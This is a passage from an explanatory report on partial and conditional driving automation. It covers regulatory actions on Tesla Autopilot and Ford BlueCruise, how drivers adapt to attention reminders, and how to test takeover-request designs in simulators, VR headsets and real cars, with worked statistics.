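
The tests are substantial, but the record on the road is still too short to settle the argument. At a typical western European rate of about five deaths per billion kilometres, roughly 0.1 deaths would be expected in 24 million kilometres, with or without the system. Each car had also covered only 600 kilometres on average, and over-reliance can take months to develop. In a letter to transport ministers, ETSC (2026) asked how the authority had assessed over-reliance "over months of ordinary use". The letter also mentions an open American investigation into whether the system fails to warn drivers when its cameras are degraded, which would be a silent failure that driver monitoring has to make up for.

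The European Union has not yet decided whether to accept the approval. Its member states may vote on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). The *Q&A* also says the product is now called Tesla Assisted Driving. ETSC reported that Sweden said earlier in the year that it might vote against it because of how the system handles speed limits.

### What happened when American regulators intervened

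The largest attempt to strengthen reminders came in December 2023, when Tesla recalled more than two million cars in the United States. The country's road-safety regulator, NHTSA, had found that Autopilot, Tesla's basic Level 2 system, might not do enough to prevent misuse. A software update made the alerts more prominent, added checks when the driver switches on automated steering, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings.

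NHTSA closed its original investigation in April 2024. It had identified 211 crashes in which a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle ahead even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. At the same time, the agency opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because some updated cars had crashed and because owners could reverse part of the remedy. Crashes after an update do not prove that it failed, since more might have happened without it. But letting drivers switch off a safeguard makes it least likely to protect those who need it most.

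BlueCruise, Ford's hands-off motorway system, monitors the driver's eyes. NHTSA began investigating it in April 2024, after two Mustang Mach-Es using it hit stationary cars on motorways at night and killed three people. When the agency extended the investigation in January 2025, it reported that Ford had designed the system not to respond to stationary objects at 62 mph (100 km/h) or above, to limit false detections. This prevents a lot of needless braking for harmless objects beside the motorway, but it also makes the driver the main protection against a stopped vehicle at those speeds.

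On 31 March 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent American crash investigator, linked the two fatal crashes to over-reliance. ETSC's letter quotes its conclusion that such systems "function primarily as convenience features rather than safety enhancements". ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) points out that several European countries already allow BlueCruise on motorways.

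### Do reminders teach attention?

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, began rating the safeguards of Level 2 systems in March 2024. It looked at whether the car monitors both eyes and hands, how quickly its reminders escalate, and whether it locks out a driver who ignores them. Of the first 14 systems, it rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, including Autopilot and BlueCruise. The ratings are based on system design, so they cannot show whether drivers of better-rated cars are more attentive.

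The institute's studies of people who used such systems for about a month come closer to answering that. In one, researchers from the institute and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 to 14 people who had never used partial automation. They drove a little more than 12,000 miles (19,000 km) with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, according to the institute's press release, which Wilson, in *Source*, reposted on an owners' forum. That is about one warning every five kilometres, or every three minutes at motorway speed. About half came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel.

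Over the month, the drivers learned to respond to the warnings faster, and fewer of the warnings escalated. But the drivers also spent more time on other activities, looked away from the road more, and triggered more first reminders. They had learned how long they could look away and what to do when the reminder came. A maker that counted only escalated warnings would have missed that its drivers were looking away more.

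The study had no group without reminders, so it cannot show that the reminders made people less attentive. Drivers may instead have come to trust the car, and without reminders they might have looked away even longer. Mütze cites a study by Reagan and colleagues in which drivers became more likely to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone the longer they had used assistance. The car in the Tesla study also judged attention by force on the steering wheel, a check that is easier to pass without looking up than a camera check.

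Drivers can still learn bad habits from a camera-based warning system if its rule is too simple. Regulation 171 allows a car to count a driver as attentive again after a 200-millisecond look at the road. A driver who repeatedly looked down for 4.8 seconds and up for 0.2 would look away 96% of the time without reaching the five-second limit. The regulation requires carmakers to have a strategy against repeated short looks away, but leaves the details to them.

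The evidence suggests that reminders are better at limiting how long each lapse lasts than how often drivers lapse. To limit both, a car should count the total time the driver has looked away over the past half-minute or so, and prompt the driver sooner if they keep needing reminders. It should also require a longer look at the road before it resets the count. People take several seconds to grasp a traffic scene, so a 200-millisecond glance shows almost nothing about what the driver has understood.

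Cars should also lock drivers out of the system sooner. Regulation 171 requires a car to disable the system for the rest of the drive only after more than one automatic stop, although makers may do so earlier. A driver who has ignored one direct control alert has already missed several signals. Suspending the system at that point would give drivers a reason to respond to the first signal.

Stricter reminders will annoy some drivers into switching the assistance off, especially if half of the reminders go to people already holding the wheel. That is a reason to make the monitoring accurate but a weak reason to make it lenient, because a driver who switches Level 2 off still has emergency braking and has to steer, which keeps their eyes on the road.

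## Testing a design in simulators, virtual reality and real cars

Several designs recommended so far are supported by one or two experiments, and some have not been tested. Suppose a carmaker wants to choose between two takeover requests for a driver who is reading while the car travels at 130 km/h, with a stopped vehicle ten seconds ahead. Design A is a chime, seat vibration and the words "Take over." Design B adds "Stopped vehicle ahead" and a picture showing which lanes are occupied. The carmaker has to decide what counts as safe enough, stage the situation, recruit drivers and measure what they do.

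### Fixing the pass mark first

Westerhuis, Stuiver and colleagues (2021), in *Framework for Testing Human Factors and Type Approval*, argue that testers should decide what is safe enough before they collect any data. A maker that sees the results first can choose whichever measure makes its design look best. The researchers cite alcohol limits as a case where research led to widely used criteria. Takeovers have no such agreed limit, so each maker has to set its own and justify it.

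They also recommend replacing the ordinary significance test with a non-inferiority test, which checks that a design is not worse than an agreed standard by more than a small margin. An ordinary test checks for a difference, and a small experiment often shows none even when one design is more dangerous. If *d* is the margin divided by the standard deviation of the drivers' scores, a non-inferiority test needs about 6.2 / *d*² drivers for an 80% chance of passing a design that meets the standard and a 5% risk of passing one that falls short by the full margin. With *d* at 0.2, the exact figure is 156 drivers. Cutting the risk to 1% and raising the chance to 95% takes 397.

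This calculation concerns the average driver, but most of the danger lies with the slowest. A maker can also set a limit on failures, such as "no more than one driver in 100 comes within a second of a collision." Even a perfect result in a small experiment says little about such a limit:

| Drivers tested, none of whom fail | Highest true failure rate compatible with the result (95% confidence) |
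|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 156 | 1.9% |
| 299 | 1% |

Testing every version of a chime with 299 drivers would be too expensive, so a manufacturer can compare versions in small experiments and run a large one only on the final design.

### Staging the takeover

*PADA-AD Test* (Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2022) describes the most complete published test procedure, developed for the German car industry's joint research association. PADA stands for perception, awareness, decision and action. The test is a 15-minute simulator drive on a three-lane motorway with 12 takeovers, meant for comparing designs during development, not for final approval.

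Before each takeover, the car drives itself at 100 km/h for about 45 seconds. The request comes when an obstacle is 221 metres ahead, which gives a time budget of eight seconds. The obstacle and any traffic behind appear only at that moment, so looking at the road beforehand doesn't help the driver, as it might on a real road.

The scenarios vary so that drivers have to look before they act. In eight of the 12, something blocks the car's lane. Half of those eight need a move to the left and half to the right. Half need one lane change and half need two. In half, a car comes up from behind in the lane the driver needs. That car starts 20 metres back at 113 km/h or 50 metres back at 130 km/h and draws level after about six seconds, so the driver has to brake and let it pass. In the other four scenarios, staying in lane is correct, which stops people from swerving out of habit.

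An obstacle in the car's own lane is also the most common scenario in the field. Schömig and colleagues cite a count in which 150 of 298 publications used one. It suits the stopped vehicle in the running example, but it provides little evidence about a motorway exit, which needs its own test.

The recipe's side task is a standard search task in which people look for the slightly larger circle on a screen low in the centre console. This keeps everyone equally busy, and the screen is low enough that they can't see the road in their peripheral vision. But the task leaves out the time it takes to handle a book and put it down, so a carmaker interested in drivers who read should use a real paperback for at least part of the test.

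The simulated car also behaved differently from a legal Level 3 car. It held its speed while it waited for the driver to take over, and switched off if the driver did nothing, whereas Regulation 157 requires a car to keep avoiding collisions during the request. The test procedure therefore measures how well drivers cope without the car's help. Westerhuis and colleagues want tests to judge the driver and the automation together, so a maker should repeat its final test with the real automatic braking switched on.

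### Comparing two designs

Each driver can try both designs or only one. The experiment needs fewer people if everyone tries both, because slow drivers are slow with either design. Half the drivers should start with one design and half with the other, since people improve with practice.

Testing each design on a separate group avoids that problem but makes differences harder to detect. Schömig's team split 30 people into three groups to compare ways of keeping drivers of Level 2 cars attentive. Drivers who got a reminder reacted sooner and seemed to have fewer close calls, but people varied so much in how they watched the road that none of the differences was statistically significant.

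The time budget can also affect which design appears better. In one experiment, 20 drivers each drove twice with an eight-second budget, once with a flashing light in the door mirror that warned of traffic behind. When there was traffic, the light made them take over sooner but did not improve the quality of the takeover. The researchers then gave 20 other drivers 5.5 seconds. The light no longer made drivers take over sooner, but those with it hit the traffic behind less often. The researchers chose eight seconds for the final recipe because people with 5.5 seconds acted before they could take in the scene. A maker should test design B with at least two time budgets, because it is meant to help drivers understand the situation.

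### Choosing the drivers

Schömig and colleagues suggest testing each version with at least ten people, which they describe as an economical number. The group should be split evenly between men and women and across four age groups, the oldest over 55. Their own experiments did not meet the age recommendation. Drivers in the two mirror-light experiments averaged 33 and 35, and nobody in an earlier test was older than 46.

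EUCAR's *CoP ADF* (2022), a code of practice from the European carmakers' research association, suggests who may be missing from test samples. It asks makers whether people with colour blindness, poor eyesight or partial hearing loss can perceive the signals, and whether an elderly or motion-sick driver can still control the car. It also recommends customer clinics, in which ordinary buyers try out a design.

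Drivers also come to a study with different ideas about what the car can do. In a technical report, ISO (2020), the international standards body, advises researchers to check these ideas with a questionnaire and then give every driver the same information. A test of a first takeover in a rented car should give drivers only as much information as a real renter would get.

### What counts as the first action

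Researchers usually time a takeover from the request until the driver turns the steering wheel 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal 10% of the way down, whichever comes first. These thresholds keep a light touch on the wheel from counting as a takeover.

Cao, Zhou and colleagues reviewed 71 papers in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* and listed ten different end points for takeover time. The steering thresholds ranged from 0.25 to 10 degrees, and the brake thresholds from 0.036% to 10%. Another 30 papers timed how long people took to switch off the automation.

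The choice matters. Take a driver who starts turning the wheel two seconds after the request, at a steady 5 degrees a second:

| Steering threshold | Recorded takeover time |
|---|---|
| 0.25° | 2.05 s |
| 2° | 2.4 s |
| 5° | 3.0 s |
| 10° | 4.0 s |

The 10-degree threshold has a worse fault at motorway speed, where a careful driver might never reach it. A smooth lane change at 130 km/h needs only about 5 degrees of steering in an ordinary car. The experiment would then record takeover times for drivers who swerved and miss those who steered gently. A 2-degree threshold is less likely to miss gentle steering, and a maker should record the whole steering trace so that others can recalculate the result.

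### Calculating takeover quality

Cao and colleagues considered 107 papers in detail and had to drop 21 because they contained no objective measure of takeover quality. About one study in five therefore timed drivers without measuring how well they drove afterwards. A maker can use the following measures, which come from Cao's review except for the near-crash count, which comes from the PADA-AD recipe:

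| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | Gap divided by closing speed, at every instant from the request until the car stops or leaves the lane; take the smallest value | Hard braking that rescued a late reaction |
| Peak acceleration | Largest braking or sideways value; some researchers combine them as the square root of the sum of their squares | Whether a strong manoeuvre was necessary |
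| Lane position | Standard deviation of the car's distance from the lane centre, for example over ten seconds after the obstacle | Depends on how long the researcher measures |
| Steering reversals | Number of times per second that the wheel turns one way and then back by at least a set angle | Changes with the angle chosen |
| Near-crashes | Number of takeovers with a time to collision below one second | Too rare to count in small samples |

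A test that records only one measure can miss a design's problems. In a small pilot by Schömig's team, six people took over after an urgent tone on one drive and a soft chime on the other. With the chime they braked later but harder, so the minimum time to collision was about the same. However, they also steered more sharply and had more trouble holding their lane afterwards.

### When the faster design is the worse one

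The following takeovers are invented. They use the running example, in which the car travels at 130 km/h (36.1 m/s) towards a stopped vehicle 361 metres ahead and the left lane is free.

The driver with design A hears "Take over," brakes after 1.8 seconds and slows at 2 m/s² for two seconds. The driver then searches the mirrors, starts to steer after six seconds and leaves the lane after eight. The driver with design B looks at the lane picture, then in the left mirror, starts to steer after 2.8 seconds and leaves the lane after 5.5, without braking.

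| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time (brake over 10% or steering over 2°) | 1.8 s | 2.8 s |
| Speed on leaving the lane | 116 km/h | 130 km/h |
| Distance left on leaving the lane | 93 m | 162 m |
| Minimum time to collision | 2.9 s | 4.5 s |
| Sideways acceleration needed to reach the lane line | At least 0.9 m/s² | At least 0.5 m/s² |

With design A, the car covers 65 metres before braking, 68 during braking and 135 after it. That leaves 93 of the 361 metres, so at 32.1 m/s the minimum is 2.9 seconds. With design B, the car covers 199 metres at a constant speed, and the remaining 162 metres take 4.5 seconds.

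Design A's takeover time is one second shorter, but design B leaves the driver 1.6 seconds more margin. The extra margin matters more, because the driver can use it if the left lane turns out not to be free. Driver A's first action was also a poor guide to the rest of the takeover, since pressing the brake did not mean that the driver had a plan.

Results from two drivers are not enough to choose between the designs, and averages alone would not be enough either. Suppose 2.9 and 4.5 seconds were the averages for large groups using designs A and B, with bell-shaped distributions. If the standard deviation is one second for A and two seconds for B, 2.9% of A's drivers and 4.0% of B's come within a second of a collision. Design B would then have the better average but more near-crashes, which could happen if most drivers understood the lane picture and a few stared at it. The pass mark should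 therefore include a limit on near-crashes as well as an average.

### From recorded video to the open road

Researchers judge a test setting by its validity, meaning how well behaviour in it matches behaviour on the road. *User interface for in-vehicle systems with on-wheel finger spreading gestures* (2021) separates absolute validity, where the numbers match in both settings, from relative validity, where an effect has the same direction in both. If takeover times were 2.0 seconds for design A and 3.0 for B in a simulator, and 1.4 and 2.1 on the road, the simulator would have relative validity only. A maker could use it to find out which design is quicker, but not to set the time budget for a takeover.

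| Setting | Good for | Poor for |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded video | Whether people notice and understand a display | Anything about driving, because nobody drives |
| Desktop simulator | Quick comparisons of sounds, wording and layouts | Looking over the shoulder, feeling the brakes |
| Moving-base simulator | Complete takeovers that can end in a crash | Real fear, months of use |
| Virtual-reality headset | Displays that nobody can build yet, traffic on all sides | Handling real objects, long drives |
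| Closed track | Real brakes, tyres and sensors | Dense traffic, surprise at high speed |
| Public road with a hidden driver | Trust, confusion about who is driving, routine requests | Emergencies, which nobody can safely stage |

Video is the cheapest way to test a design. *Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays* used it to test step-by-step windscreen graphics in sessions of 15 to 20 minutes. Participants sat 65 to 70 centimetres from a 24-inch monitor, which fills only about 43 degrees of the view, too little to show door mirrors.

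A moving-base simulator tilts and shifts the driver's seat to imitate braking and cornering. Schömig and colleagues recommend using one where possible, particularly for testing a brake jolt. The motion is weaker than in a real car, and the simulator study *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a recommendation to reproduce 50% to 60% of the real motion. A driver who feels half the force may brake harder than on the road, so peak accelerations from simulators are better for comparing designs than for predicting what a passenger will feel in a real car.

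According to the review *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a simulator's validity depends on what the researchers measure, so a more realistic simulator is not always more valid. *Analysis of a Driving Simulator's Steering System* reports that a fixed simulator with a 180-degree view has relative validity for how steadily people keep their lane position and following distance. But realism can affect the results of takeover experiments. *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis of 36 simulator papers, found that simpler tests in less realistic simulators were associated with shorter takeover times and fewer crashes. A carmaker that tests only on a desktop simulator may therefore give drivers too little time to take over.

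Closed-track tests have real physics but usually few drivers. Li and colleagues tested two Level 2 cars in Chengdu with two young, experienced drivers and averaged three runs of each scenario, which can hide a run in which the car failed. Schömig's team considered moving their test to a track but concluded that it would take a lot of adjustment for little benefit.

Unlike a simulator, a road test with a hidden driver puts people in real traffic with real consequences. The Gothenburg study that found drivers confusing Level 2 with Level 3 was a test of this kind. *VR Human-Centric Winter Lane Detection* cites work in which drivers' hearts beat faster in a real car than in a simulation. But the hidden driver is there to prevent danger, so the participant takes over on a safe stretch of road. The method therefore suits the motorway exit scenario much better than the stopped vehicle scenario.

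### What a headset adds

A virtual-reality headset shows each eye a slightly different picture and redraws it as the head moves. Unlike with a flat monitor, the driver can look over a shoulder, lean forward to see past the windscreen pillar, or judge from depth whether a graphic floats in front of a car or sits on it. Depth and head movement matter most for augmented-reality displays, because their graphics have to stay on an object as the driver's head moves.

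A headset also lets engineers cheaply test displays that no factory can make. By changing software, they can cover the whole windscreen with graphics, run lights along the doors, or replace a first-person marker with a bird's-eye picture. *DReyeVR* (2022) describes an open-source headset simulator with eye tracking that costs less than $5,000 to build. A headset would also suit an experiment that display research lacks, in which drivers meet the same conflict with a view from the seat and with a view from above, and then take over.

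*Visuomotor coordination on the road* uses a typical virtual-reality set-up. The participant sits in a real car seat with a wheel and pedals made for racing games, and wears a headset with a built-in eye tracker. The virtual town covers about 11 square kilometres and includes ten dangerous situations.

### What a headset takes away

A driver wearing a virtual reality headset cannot see their own hands, the steering wheel or any real book they are holding. Some headsets draw virtual hands, but these may lag or miss a finger. Researchers therefore move side tasks to a virtual screen, which leaves the driver with nothing to put down before taking over. Takeover times measured in a headset can be too short as a result, or too long because the driver has to find the wheel by touch.

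The headset in that set-up shows about 110 degrees, while people see nearly 200. Lights along the doors may fall outside the picture, so a display that works at the edge of vision will seem less effective in the headset than it is. The picture is also coarse, with 1,440 pixels across each eye, or about 13 per degree, while normal eyesight can use around 60. A stopped vehicle 361 metres ahead would be about four pixels wide. The driver has to get much closer in the headset than on a real road before the shape looks like a car, which exaggerates the value of a marker or a spoken reason. Newer headsets are sharper but still don't match normal eyesight.

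The headset's eye tracker is accurate to between 0.5 and 1.1 degrees. At 361 metres, that is an error of 3 to 7 metres, or up to two lanes, so it cannot show whether the driver looked at the stopped vehicle or at the lane beside it. The lenses also keep the eyes focused at a fixed distance, so a headset test cannot show how much a windscreen display reduces refocusing.

Discomfort limits how long a test in a virtual reality headset can last. Participants see the car accelerate but don't feel it, which makes some of them sick, and those who drop out are unlikely to be a random sample. Participants can't easily read for half an hour before a takeover request, so headsets suit tests of displays better than tests of drowsiness. They also know that nothing can hit them, as they do in any simulator.

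### How well headset results hold up

Weidner and colleagues (2017) tested the same lane-changing task on an ordinary screen, a stereoscopic screen and a headset. People drove about equally well with all three, but those who used the headset felt sicker. Because the task required drivers to follow signs, the result is better evidence for using headsets to measure steering than to measure takeovers.

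The evidence on noticing hazards is similar. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* describes a study in which people wearing a headset spotted hazards as well as people in an advanced simulator did. But it counted only one validation of a headset for driving research by 2021, and described the validity of headsets for many tasks as still unknown. Matching a simulator is also weaker evidence than matching real driving. The paper found only one study that compared a high-fidelity simulator with real driving, and the numbers matched only in moderately to highly demanding traffic.

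Field of view also affects how drivers respond to hazards. Malone and Brünken (2021), in *Hazard Perception, Presence, and Simulation Sickness*, cite earlier research in which drivers with three monitors adjusted their speed for possible hazards sooner than drivers with one, especially if they were experienced. Experienced drivers apparently use the sides of the picture. A headset lets them turn to look, but it shows less at a glance than a wide simulator.

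Two studies of training come closest to testing headsets for takeovers. In *Light Virtual Reality systems for the training of conditionally automated vehicle drivers* (2018), people learned to use a Level 3 car with a headset, a fixed simulator or a printed manual, then took a test drive in a high-end simulator. The training method affected how they took over, and they liked the headset best. *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars* (2020) compared no training, a video, a simple virtual drive and a more realistic one. Only the realistic drive improved the quality of people's first takeover. Practice in a headset evidently carries over to another simulator if people can act much as they would in a car. Neither study shows that takeover times measured in a headset match those on the road.

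Mixed reality may remove some of these limits. *Portobello* (2024) describes a system for running a simulator study in a real, moving car, where a headset adds virtual road users to the view outside. The driver feels real motion while reacting to virtual pedestrians, who cannot be hurt. Researchers can also run the same study in the laboratory and compare the results, a direct check on validity that most headset studies lack.

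A sensible order for testing designs A and B is a headset to settle the layout of the lane picture, then a moving-base simulator to measure takeovers with traffic in the next lane, then a hidden-driver test to see whether people understand the request at a real exit.

### Drivers who know what is coming

In any setting, participants know that the experiment is testing something. The PADA-AD drive has 12 takeover requests in 15 minutes, about as many as a real driver might get in two years. Schömig and colleagues found strong learning and expectation effects in their pilot, so they cut the number of scenarios from 15 to 12 and included more in which the driver should stay in lane.

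Practice can also erase the effect that researchers want to measure. In the study of familiarisation tours, the untrained drivers had caught up with the best-trained group after three requests, so an average over 12 takeovers would have hidden most of the benefit of training. The first takeover is the one that matters on the road, so a maker should analyse each driver's first takeover separately. It should also skip the practice drive when testing whether people understand the request without help.

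Testing each driver several times can make a sample look larger than it is. Twenty drivers who each face eight obstacle scenarios produce 160 takeovers, but a driver who is slow in one scenario tends to be slow in the others. If the correlation between one person's takeovers is 0.5, the 160 takeovers give as much information about drivers in general as one takeover each from about 36 people (160 / (1 + 7 × 0.5)).

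ISO's report says that a short period of use tends to improve takeovers, because people learn what the car can do, while long use with hardly any requests can make them complacent. A laboratory session measures only the first effect. A participant may take over seven times in a morning, and no experiment covered here has tested someone who has had no request for eight months.

The results also look better because many of the experiments on displays and signals recruited students in their early twenties, who see well, refocus quickly and are used to screens. Older buyers, who are more likely to be able to afford a Level 3 car, probably need at least as long to respond.

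### What the road has shown so far

There appear to be no public data on how owners of Level 3 cars take over. The closest figures cover 1,143 takeovers by manufacturers' test drivers in real cars. Liang and colleagues note that the average takeover time ranged from 0.83 seconds at one manufacturer to 3.10 seconds at another. The difference may reflect how each company defined a takeover as much as how its drivers behaved.

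Crash records cannot be used to work out how often takeover requests fail. Since 2021, the American regulator NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems and, separately, automated driving systems. The automated category covers Levels 3 to 5, so it groups private cars that ask their owners to take over with robotaxis that have nobody at the wheel. The reports also cover only crashes, so they leave out the requests that went well, which are needed to calculate a failure rate.

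There has also been little to record, because the Level 3 cars on sale worked in few places and the drivers of China's pilot cars are not ordinary customers.

The recorders that Regulation 157 requires hold some of the missing information. Their timing is too coarse to compare takeover times between designs, but it is good enough to count unanswered requests and automatic stops. Under EUCAR's code, makers should keep checking after sales begin whether drivers lose skill, trust the system too much or misuse it, and should establish early what data they can legally collect.

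Counting dangerous responses to takeover requests across a fleet of cars would reveal rare problems that an experiment would probably miss. Suppose one request in 1,000 ends with the driver doing something dangerous. An experiment with 300 drivers, each given one request, would have a 74% chance of including no such case. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each issue six requests a year would produce about 60 a year.
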